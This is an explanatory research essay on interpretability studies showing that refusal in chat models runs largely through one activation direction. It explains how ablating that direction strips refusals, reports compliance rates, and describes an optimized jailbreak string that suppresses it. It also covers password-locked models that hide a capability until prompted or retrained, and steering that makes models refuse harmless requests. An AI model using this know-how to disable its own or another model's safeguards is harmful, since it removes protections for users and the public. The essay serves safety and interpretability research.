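# Why refusal in language models sits in a single direction while capabilities appear distributed

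## Directions, dispositions and capabilities in a language model

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before releasing one as a chat assistant, companies train it further to follow most instructions and decline some. An assistant asked to help with a poisoning, for example, will usually refuse politely. Researchers have spent several years looking inside these models for what produces such refusals, partly out of curiosity about how the networks work and partly because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also change them.

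In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that deleting one direction from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) largely stopped it refusing and left its other abilities almost intact. Nobody has found a comparably small target for a skill such as programming or writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Why would refusal depend on a single direction when skills appear to be distributed across the whole network? And how much of the contrast is real, given that people tend to measure the two differently? The answers matter to developers worried about misuse because they bear on whether to change what a model is inclined to do or to remove its ability to do it.

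### How a transformer processes a request

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. This is the start of the token's residual stream: a running vector, one per token, that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Leaving out some details such as normalization, a layer does two things to the vector xᵢ of the token at position i:

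x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first line is attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At the end of "the capital of France is", a head can fetch information from the token "France". A head can only use the current token and earlier ones, which is why the formula stops at xᵢ. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream, then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and produces the next token, then repeats the process for the token after that.

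Both steps are additions, so whatever one layer writes stays in the stream for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. This is why it makes sense to ask what a model stores along one direction.

Language models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. It doesn't pick up a settled habit of answering. Given a dangerous question, a purely pretrained model might continue with an answer or with five more questions. Developers instill the habit in post-training, by training the model on instructions paired with good responses and rewarding the responses that people or other models prefer. They include harmful requests for which the preferred response is to decline.

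As a first approximation, a language model gets its skills from pretraining and its dispositions from post-training. This fits older models better than recent ones, because developers now also improve skills in post-training, using large amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

### Finding a direction, removing it, adding it

A direction, in this context, is a vector of length 1 in the same space as the activations. An activation's component along a direction is a single number, which you get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The refusal direction comes from a simple comparison. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

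r = (mean on harmful requests) − (mean on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂.

Suppose a model had only three numbers in its residual stream. Its mean activation is (4, 3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, −1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4, 0), where the third number is 0 because it is the same in both means. The length of r is 5, so the unit vector in its direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The harmful mean has a component of 4.8 along r̂ and the harmless mean has a component of −0.2, so the gap between them is 5, the length of r.

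Directional ablation removes an activation's component along r̂ so that the model can't use it:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the component, a single number, and multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector that can be subtracted from x. For r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation x = (5, 5, 2), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0) leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The component along r̂ is now zero, and everything at right angles to r̂, including the third number, is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

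In the toy model ablation destroys a third of the space. In a real one it destroys one dimension out of thousands, which is a large part of why such an edit *could* leave other abilities alone. (Whether it does is an empirical matter.)

Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Adding r to a harmless activation such as (1, 0, 3) gives (4, 4, 3) and raises the component along r̂ from 0.6 to 5.6, slightly above the average for harmful requests. If the model then refuses a harmless request, such as listing the benefits of yoga, the direction evidently influences refusal.

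The comparison that produces r uses two kinds of request and no refusals. From the calculation alone, r̂ could track harmfulness, alarming vocabulary, or an accidental difference in how the two sets were written. Only the effects of removing or adding r̂ justify calling it the "refusal direction".

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Philosophers often use fragility as an example of a disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) identifies two parts of a disposition, a characteristic manifestation (breaking) and a counterfactual that typically holds (if the glass were dropped, it would break). A language model's disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, so "this model refuses harmful requests" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies which requests, under what instructions, and how often.

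A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts, steers or lightly trains it to try. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it more strictly. For a model M, a range of queries q and a range of prompts p, the capability is present if the average score E[m(M; q, p)] stays significantly above a baseline τ and holds under small changes of wording. The score is averaged so that one working program produced by luck doesn't count as an ability to program.

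A claim about a disposition concerns one set of circumstances, while a claim about a capability is true if the model reliably succeeds in at least one of many possible circumstances. One good prompt can therefore establish a capability, but repeated failures can't fully rule it out, because the right prompt may be hard to find. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes this point and adds the sensible restriction that the prompt mustn't supply the skill. For example, the prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

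A capability seems to be a kind of disposition, the disposition to succeed if one tries, and *Extended Intelligence* defines intelligence in roughly this way. It is still useful to distinguish what a model does by default from what would happen if it attempted a task.

People who measure these things have found that the two behave differently as quantities. In the measurement literature the usual word for a disposition is "propensity", and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success on a task in two ways. For a capability of level θ on a task of difficulty b, they use the standard curve from educational testing,

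P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function rising from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it rises. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when θ lies inside a band. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value. A very cautious model misses it by taking the $10, a reckless one by gambling on the $500.

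Refusal fits the second picture fairly well. A model should refuse harmful requests, but it is useless if it refuses everything. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of general-purpose AI, also separates the two notions. It lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among model capabilities and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully among model propensities.

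### Three models that don't write the program

Definitions are easy to state but harder to apply to awkward cases. For example, a user might ask three different models for a program and get nothing usable from any of them.

The first model refuses a request for a script to kill a stalled process because of the word "kill". If the same model writes the script when the user says "stop" instead, then it has the capability, along with a disposition to refuse that wrongly applies to this request. A model trained to refuse still has the capability, even when the refusal is appropriate. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) groups refusal training with output filters, as methods that restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability in place.

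The second model writes a program that doesn't run, and its programs still fail when the user rewords the request, supplies worked examples and allows more time. It is disposed to help but probably lacks the capability. For the reason above, no one can be certain that a capability is missing, but the conclusion is stronger the more thoroughly people have looked for it. The EU code therefore asks providers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning (further training on a small, targeted set of examples), before they conclude that a model can't do something.

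The third model also writes broken programs, but it writes good ones after brief retraining. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately built models like this. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. On tasks that called for long written answers, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The original training had given these models a disposition to answer badly without removing their capability to answer well.

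That verdict is easy to reach because the researchers hid the skill themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether brief retraining uncovered a skill or taught it, and the definitions can classify the same skill differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if it takes explicit training. The broader definition, which allows light training, suits a model with public weights, since anyone who has the weights can train it, but it leaves open how much training counts as light.

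Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before any training begins. They propose to measure what the training put in. For each training example, take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example, subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

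EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

The total, in bits, estimates how much generally useful structure the training added to the weights. A broad improvement for very few bits suggests that the skill was already there. Roland and colleagues use a cruder test with a fixed amount of training data. After removing a subject from a model, they fine-tune it on 512 passages about that subject, roughly half a million tokens, and measure how much of the knowledge returns. They accept that with far more data, even a model that had never seen the subject would learn some of it. In borderline cases, then, whether a capability counts as present depends on how much training one is willing to call elicitation, and there may be no more precise way to decide.

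### Two senses of "localized"

The word "localized" is at least as ambiguous as "capability". A behaviour is localized in activations if only a few directions control it, even if many parts of the network write to or read from them. It is localized in components if it depends on only a few attention heads, neurons or weights.

A behaviour can be localized to a single direction in activations and still be distributed across many of the model's heads and neurons. The activation (5, 5, 2) from the earlier example has a component of 7 along r̂. If 50 different heads and neurons each contributed 0.14 of it, knocking out any one of them would lower the component only to 6.86, and the model would still refuse. Ablating the direction would lower it to zero. Conversely, a single attention head that copies names from earlier in a text needs many directions, because it has to be able to write any of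 thousands of names.

Real models show both kinds of localization, in subspaces of activations and in individual components. *Talking Heads* describes layers that communicate by writing into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. One such channel in GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) has just three dimensions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace behaviour to individual MLP neurons. They find that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts.

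People usually state the puzzle about refusal in a way that mixes claims about activations with claims about components. "Refusal is a single direction" is a claim about activations, and it could be true whether five components write that direction or five thousand. "Programming is spread all over the network" is normally a claim about components, meaning that no small set of neurons or weights seems to hold the skill. Both kinds of claim could be true of the same behaviour. A fair comparison has to ask the same question about refusal and the skill, and the skill should preferably be fairly narrow, since "programming" covers many skills.

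Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Necessary here means that removing the direction stops refusal on inputs that normally cause it, and sufficient means that adding the direction causes refusal on inputs that normally don't. Both claims hold only for the inputs tested, and only while the rest of the network is working normally. A direction can meet both conditions without containing the mechanism that produces refusal, just as an ignition key starts a car without containing the engine. Other directions may also be necessary.

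Being necessary for a skill is too weak a test of whether a direction is specific to it. If the directions that carry word order were removed, a model would stop writing working programs, but it would also stop doing nearly everything else. A small set of directions specific to programming would have to be necessary for programming but not for other abilities. The refusal direction meets this standard when a model's other abilities survive its removal. Sufficiency is a harder test for a skill to pass. Adding a vector may activate a skill that the weights already support, but it's difficult to see how one vector could supply the many facts and routines that a model without the skill would lack.

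## The finding that one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues first set out to find the "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that make a chat model decline. In their April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they explain that the usual methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal worked. They then guessed that many kinds of harmful requests might all raise one quantity in the residual stream, and that a model refuses once this quantity is high. If so, erasing the quantity should stop refusals and adding it should cause them.

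Later that year, in a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on their 13 models, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate vectors by taking the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions at the end of the prompt. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". They then considered only vectors that, on 32 harmless prompts, made refusal more likely than not when added and left the model's responses almost unchanged when removed. From these, they kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal on 32 other harmful prompts.

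The "single" direction is therefore the best of many, and sparing ordinary behaviour was one of the criteria for choosing it.

### Removing the direction and adding it

To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers ablated it while each model answered 100 new harmful requests in ten categories, from harassment to malware. The models normally refuse nearly all of these requests, but they refused far fewer with the direction ablated. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

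The two measures differ because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more competent. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round. The edited Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with something close to a bath bomb recipe, using baking soda, citric acid, Epsom salt and essential oils.

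To test whether the vector was enough to cause refusal, the researchers added it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list some present continuous verbs, saying it would be "illegal and unethical". This reason suggests that the vector makes a harmless request look like a harmful one, which would fit the way the researchers computed it. They leave open whether the direction represents "harm", "danger" or no concept that people have a word for.

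This second effect varied a lot between models. On the validation prompts, adding the vector to Llama-3 8B raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7, which is near certainty. In Llama-3 70B, the average reached only 0.13, equivalent to a probability of about 53%, so its vector barely met the condition for selection. The evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is therefore weak in one of the largest models tested, although ablation worked well there.

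### What happened to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks before and after the edit to see whether the models kept their other abilities. The table shows scores on three of these benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
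| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss was under 1%, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on school mathematics, about an eighth of its score.

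TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. I hesitate to call this a loss of ability because many of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where a good answer involves pushing back.

When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise. The edited model had mostly lost this tendency to object. It called the question "the eternal question" and offered possible motives, though its answer still included a caveat that there was no definitive proof.

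Ablation stops refusals about as well as subtracting the vector does, but it disturbs the model less. Subtraction pushes the activations for harmless requests into a range where they rarely fall, while ablation moves them only a little. On text typical of its own answers, Llama-3 8B had a prediction error of 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

Removing even one dimension out of thousands can harm a model's other abilities. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the chosen vector in Llama-3.1-8B with two rejected candidates. Ablating the chosen vector cut refusals from 99% to 2% and lowered the MMLU score by half a point. Ablating one rejected candidate left refusals unchanged and lowered the MMLU score by 2.7 points. Ablating the other reduced refusals only to 55% and lowered the score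 on a set of science questions from 52.4 to 32.8. Preserving other abilities evidently depends a good deal on the selection step.

Studies of newer models differ on how much ablating the refusal direction harms capabilities. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest drop under ablation was 2.1 points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Ablation typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% of the original score. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. The MMLU test allowed only four tokens per answer, which left little room for small errors to accumulate, but they might well accumulate over a long chain of thought. The two teams may also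 have ablated rather different directions, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found theirs by comparing requests the models refused with requests they answered.

The 2024 paper's evidence that abilities survive removing the refusal direction is strongest for general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. None of its six benchmarks tests whether a model can write a program, so the claim that programming ability also survives is an inference, though a reasonable one.

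### System prompts and the meaning of "single"

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models (79.2% with it and 74.8% without it for Qwen 7B).

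Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues suspected this difference explained the gap between the two families, so they gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of requests and Qwen 14B with 78.0%. They then tried 12 system prompts on both families. Qwen 7B's compliance rate averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and Llama-2 7B's averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Llama-2 seems to be more responsive to system prompts in general.

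Any refusal that survives ablation can't depend on the direction. Incompetence can't explain Llama-2 7B's low compliance rate either, since the same edited model complied with most requests when the system prompt was removed. Llama-2 must therefore have another way to refuse when the system prompt is present. One plausible way is ordinary instruction-following, since a model that follows instructions will decline harmful requests if told to.

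"Single" is best understood to mean that, in each model, removing one well-chosen vector is enough to stop most refusals when nothing else in the prompt calls for them. Other vectors might also work, and some refusals might not depend on this one. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof.

In reasoning models, the chain of thought can also affect refusal, because the model's written reasoning becomes part of the input to everything that follows. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that steering a model away from refusal works less well if its original chain of thought stays in place. It also finds that a compliant chain of thought produced under steering still influences the model after the steering stops.

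The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI trained to reason about written safety policies, are hard to reconcile. On 24 requests that the model normally refuses, Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a direction and obtained average compliance scores of 0.52 to 0.56 out of 1, depending on how they extracted the direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best direction flipped only 4% of refusals on a more varied set of requests while keeping the output coherent. Another direction flipped 88% but made the output incoherent. Differences in the requests and the scoring may explain some of the gap, but the clear result of 2024 doesn't carry over to this model in either study.

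### One direction in many languages

The refusal direction extracted from English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it doesn't merely reflect English wording. Wang and colleagues machine-translated the English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Polish, Arabic, Korean and Yoruba, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance in every language and model they tested. They then extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction lowered compliance, and adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced it to zero in most languages.

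The refusal directions from different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. Directions extracted from Yoruba were the exception and transferred poorly. The three models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any edit.

Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to test whether Yoruba was a special case (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with in each language.

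| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |

The English direction works in every language tested, and the Belarusian one mostly does too. The Bashkir direction does almost nothing in English. Ivanova concludes that directions transfer only from languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably. This seems right, since the difference between the two averages will be mostly noise if a model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a language. The Tajik direction still had some effect, though, raising compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The study covers one model, and the author checked the translations without being a native speaker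 of the three languages.

### A channel that refusals pass through

The refusal direction seems to be a shared channel between the parts of the model that recognize a harmful request and the parts that produce a refusal. It is like a single wire connecting fire sensors in every room to alarm bells on every floor. Cutting the wire silences the bells, and putting a current through it sets them off when there is no fire.

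Several observations favour this reading over the idea that the direction is where refusal is stored. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons were muddled. It could also still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to say exactly that. So the edited model could still sort requests and produce the words of a refusal. Four pretrained models without chat training also showed a high component along the direction on harmful prompts, even though such models don't refuse them by default, so the signal can evidently be present without causing refusal.

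Some jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, seem to work by suppressing the same direction. The researchers gave Qwen 1.8B harmful requests followed by a nonsensical string, algorithmically optimized to cause compliance. The component along the direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The test used one string in one small model, so it only illustrates how such an attack can work.

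Languages share the refusal direction, but refusal can still fail in some of them because models recognize harm less well there. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests form clearly separate clusters in English and overlap more in other languages, and that the harmful requests models failed to refuse lay between the clusters. They describe the refusal direction as downstream of recognizing harm.

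Some evidence suggests that a similar refusal direction exists in networks with a different architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into the activations of a model without attention, where the direction still controls refusal.

The idea that refusal passes through one channel leaves a lot unexplained. When the researchers published their first post, they didn't fully understand how a model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions to test only whether a direction is relevant, which is a weaker claim than that refusal passes through it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) directly challenges the idea of one shared channel. In Gemma-2-9B, one group of features produces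 refusals on safety grounds and another produces deflections in which the model talks about itself. The effects of ablating these groups at different layers favour two separate circuits over two detectors that feed a common refusal mechanism.

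## How many directions and components refusal involves

If a single direction controls refusal, it should do so regardless of why the model declines, whether the user asks for a bomb recipe, asks about a missing attachment or invites the model to dinner. Arditi and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their result left this open.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues gathered prompts for 11 kinds of refusal from four datasets. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil because they need abilities it lacks, treat it as a person, omit necessary information or have no definite answer. The last consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by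 mistake. For each kind, they computed the difference in means between prompts that call for refusal and benign prompts in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 meaning parallel and 0 meaning at right angles. Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical in Gemma-2-9B, although only 18 of the 55 pairs of refusal directions fall in that range. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were much closer (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal had an average similarity above 0.95.

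A similarity of 0.5 is still high, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But some of the resemblance comes from the method, since the calculation for ten of the 11 directions subtracts benign prompts drawn from the same pool.

Strong steering along almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of benign ones. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect in Qwen-7B. Results at moderate strengths are more informative, because differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses everything. At one such strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction.

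Most of that range reflects differences in how strongly each direction must be applied. Six of the directions each had a strength at which Gemma refused 65–71% of benign prompts, and at those strengths it refused 95–100% of harmful ones. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is therefore nearly the same for these directions, as the paper claims, although a difference would be hard to see when refusal of harmful prompts is so close to 100%.

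The choice of direction had a clearer effect on Gemma's reasons for refusing. When it was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it answered a question about stealing from an old lady with the explanation that an AI can't steal. All 25 sampled refusals under this direction cited the model's limitations, while all 25 under the main safety direction cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3 8B.

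Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to features that the different refusals share. For each kind of refusal, they used a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma to list the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. Lists that long probably include many features that barely separate the prompts, so the refusals may have less in common than the overlap suggests.

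### Why ablation depends on the prompts

A direction that only partly aligns with the one that triggers refusal can work well for steering but poorly for ablation. Suppose r̂ is the direction that triggers refusal and b̂ is another direction whose cosine similarity with r̂ is c. Adding αb̂ to an activation raises its component along r̂ by αc, so a larger α can make up for a small c. Ablating b̂ from an activation that lies along r̂ leaves a fraction 1 − c² of that component. If c is 0.5, 75% remains, and ablation has no coefficient like α to increase. Two directions can therefore work equally well for causing refusals even if ablating one does little to prevent the refusals that the other triggers.

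At first sight, the paper's ablation results fit this expectation. The researchers tested each direction on a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt, using only prompts the model normally refuses. The table shows the percentage of refusals that ablation stopped.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety direction | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| "All 11 kinds", main text | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
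| All 11 kinds, average of five samples, appendix | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Curated safety prompts, appendix | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The appendix results don't support reading the second row as evidence that a direction has to draw on many kinds of refusal to control them all. There, directions built from all 11 kinds performed much worse on average, as the third row shows. The 87.1% figure for Qwen is listed in the appendix as the result for a set of 32 curated harmful prompts from a single safety dataset. The main-text figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples from a more selective mixture.

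The main safety direction came from the same safety dataset. In Qwen, a direction from one selection of its prompts stopped 12.5% of refusals, while a direction from another selection stopped 87.1%. The benign prompts also differed, and may matter as much as the harmful ones.

The paper's text also says the safety direction suppresses safety refusals while leaving many others in place. This doesn't fit the first row of the table, where that direction stopped only 2.5% to 8.4% of refusals on safety and content-policy grounds on the mixed prompts. The claim is based on a separate test with 47 harmful prompts of each kind. After ablation, Gemma refused at most 15% of any kind of safety prompt, but 34–45% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. The two tests probably used different "safety directions". The curated direction stopped 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals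 on the mixed prompts and 25% of the rest, which fits the paper's description much better.

The effect of a single direction evidently depends on the prompts on both sides of the subtraction and on which refusals it is meant to stop. It probably also depends on how the direction was chosen. Arditi and colleagues tried many candidates and kept the best, whereas a direction not selected for its effect may do almost nothing, even to the kind of refusal it came from. With the curated prompts, a single direction stopped 92% of safety refusals in Qwen and 65% in Llama, so the 2024 finding still holds in a somewhat weaker form for safety refusals, but not for every way a model can decline.

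### Cones of refusal directions

Several directions can also control the same kind of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. Under ablation, the resulting directions worked about as well as those found by subtracting averages and had milder side effects. For example, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

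They then looked for whole regions of directions that work. Given N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other, a cone contains every combination of them with non-negative weights:

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one λᵢ > 0

A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional cone is one corner of three-dimensional space. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that cones of up to five dimensions controlled refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. Refusal cones could have more dimensions in larger models, possibly because those models' activations have more room for distinct directions.

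A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. A model might refuse whenever its activation's component along r̂ = (1, 0) exceeds 6, and a harmful request might produce the activation (10, 0). Ablating the direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves (5, −5), and ablating (0.71, −0.71) leaves (5, 5). Either ablation reduces the component along r̂ to 5 and stops the refusal, as does ablating any direction between them. The two directions are at right angles, yet the model has only one trigger. Ablation works best in the middle of this cone and worst at its edges, and Wollschläger and colleagues likewise observed that the edges tend to fail first.

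Orthogonal directions can also interact as the activation passes through the network. If r and v are orthogonal, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point. But a neuron in a later layer might read the component along v and write to r, so ablating v would also weaken the component along r in the layers that follow. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, and ablating either of them weakened the other in later layers.

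They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. By adding this requirement to the search, they found several directions independent of the usual one and of each other. Each stopped more refusals than random vectors did, though later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together stopped more refusals than ablating any one of them, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the usual direction.

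The effects of the independent directions add up, which makes them better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are. The usual direction is also efficient, since it took about four independent ones to beat it. However, the researchers trained all of these directions towards the same target responses, which they had produced with the usual direction.

### Recognizing harm and carrying out a refusal

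A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't recognize the harm, or because it recognized the harm and answered anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness along a direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to judge a harmless instruction harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment. A model can also refuse a request it judges harmless.

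Later studies have confirmed the separation in other models. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth and is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, along an axis that is much the same in English and several Indian languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to that axis at every layer, and its length grows from about 2 in an early layer to 82 in a late one.

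Models don't all base refusal on the same judgment, however. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that refusal depends on harm in two of the four models it compares, and on broad moral content in a third. The fourth was unclear. (For one of the first two, the evidence is only correlational.)

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced how models recognize harmful prompts and refuse them in 18 pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its chat version. They measured recognition by training probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using what each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. They measured refusal by converting the residual stream into token scores before and after each addition and recording how far the addition shifted the balance from compliance words to refusal words.

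Attention carried clearer information about harm than the MLPs did in all 36 models, especially in early layers. The MLPs wrote more of the refusal in all 18 chat models, mostly near the end of the network. The pretrained models could already separate harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the chat models, but every chat model wrote the refusal more strongly than its pretrained partner.

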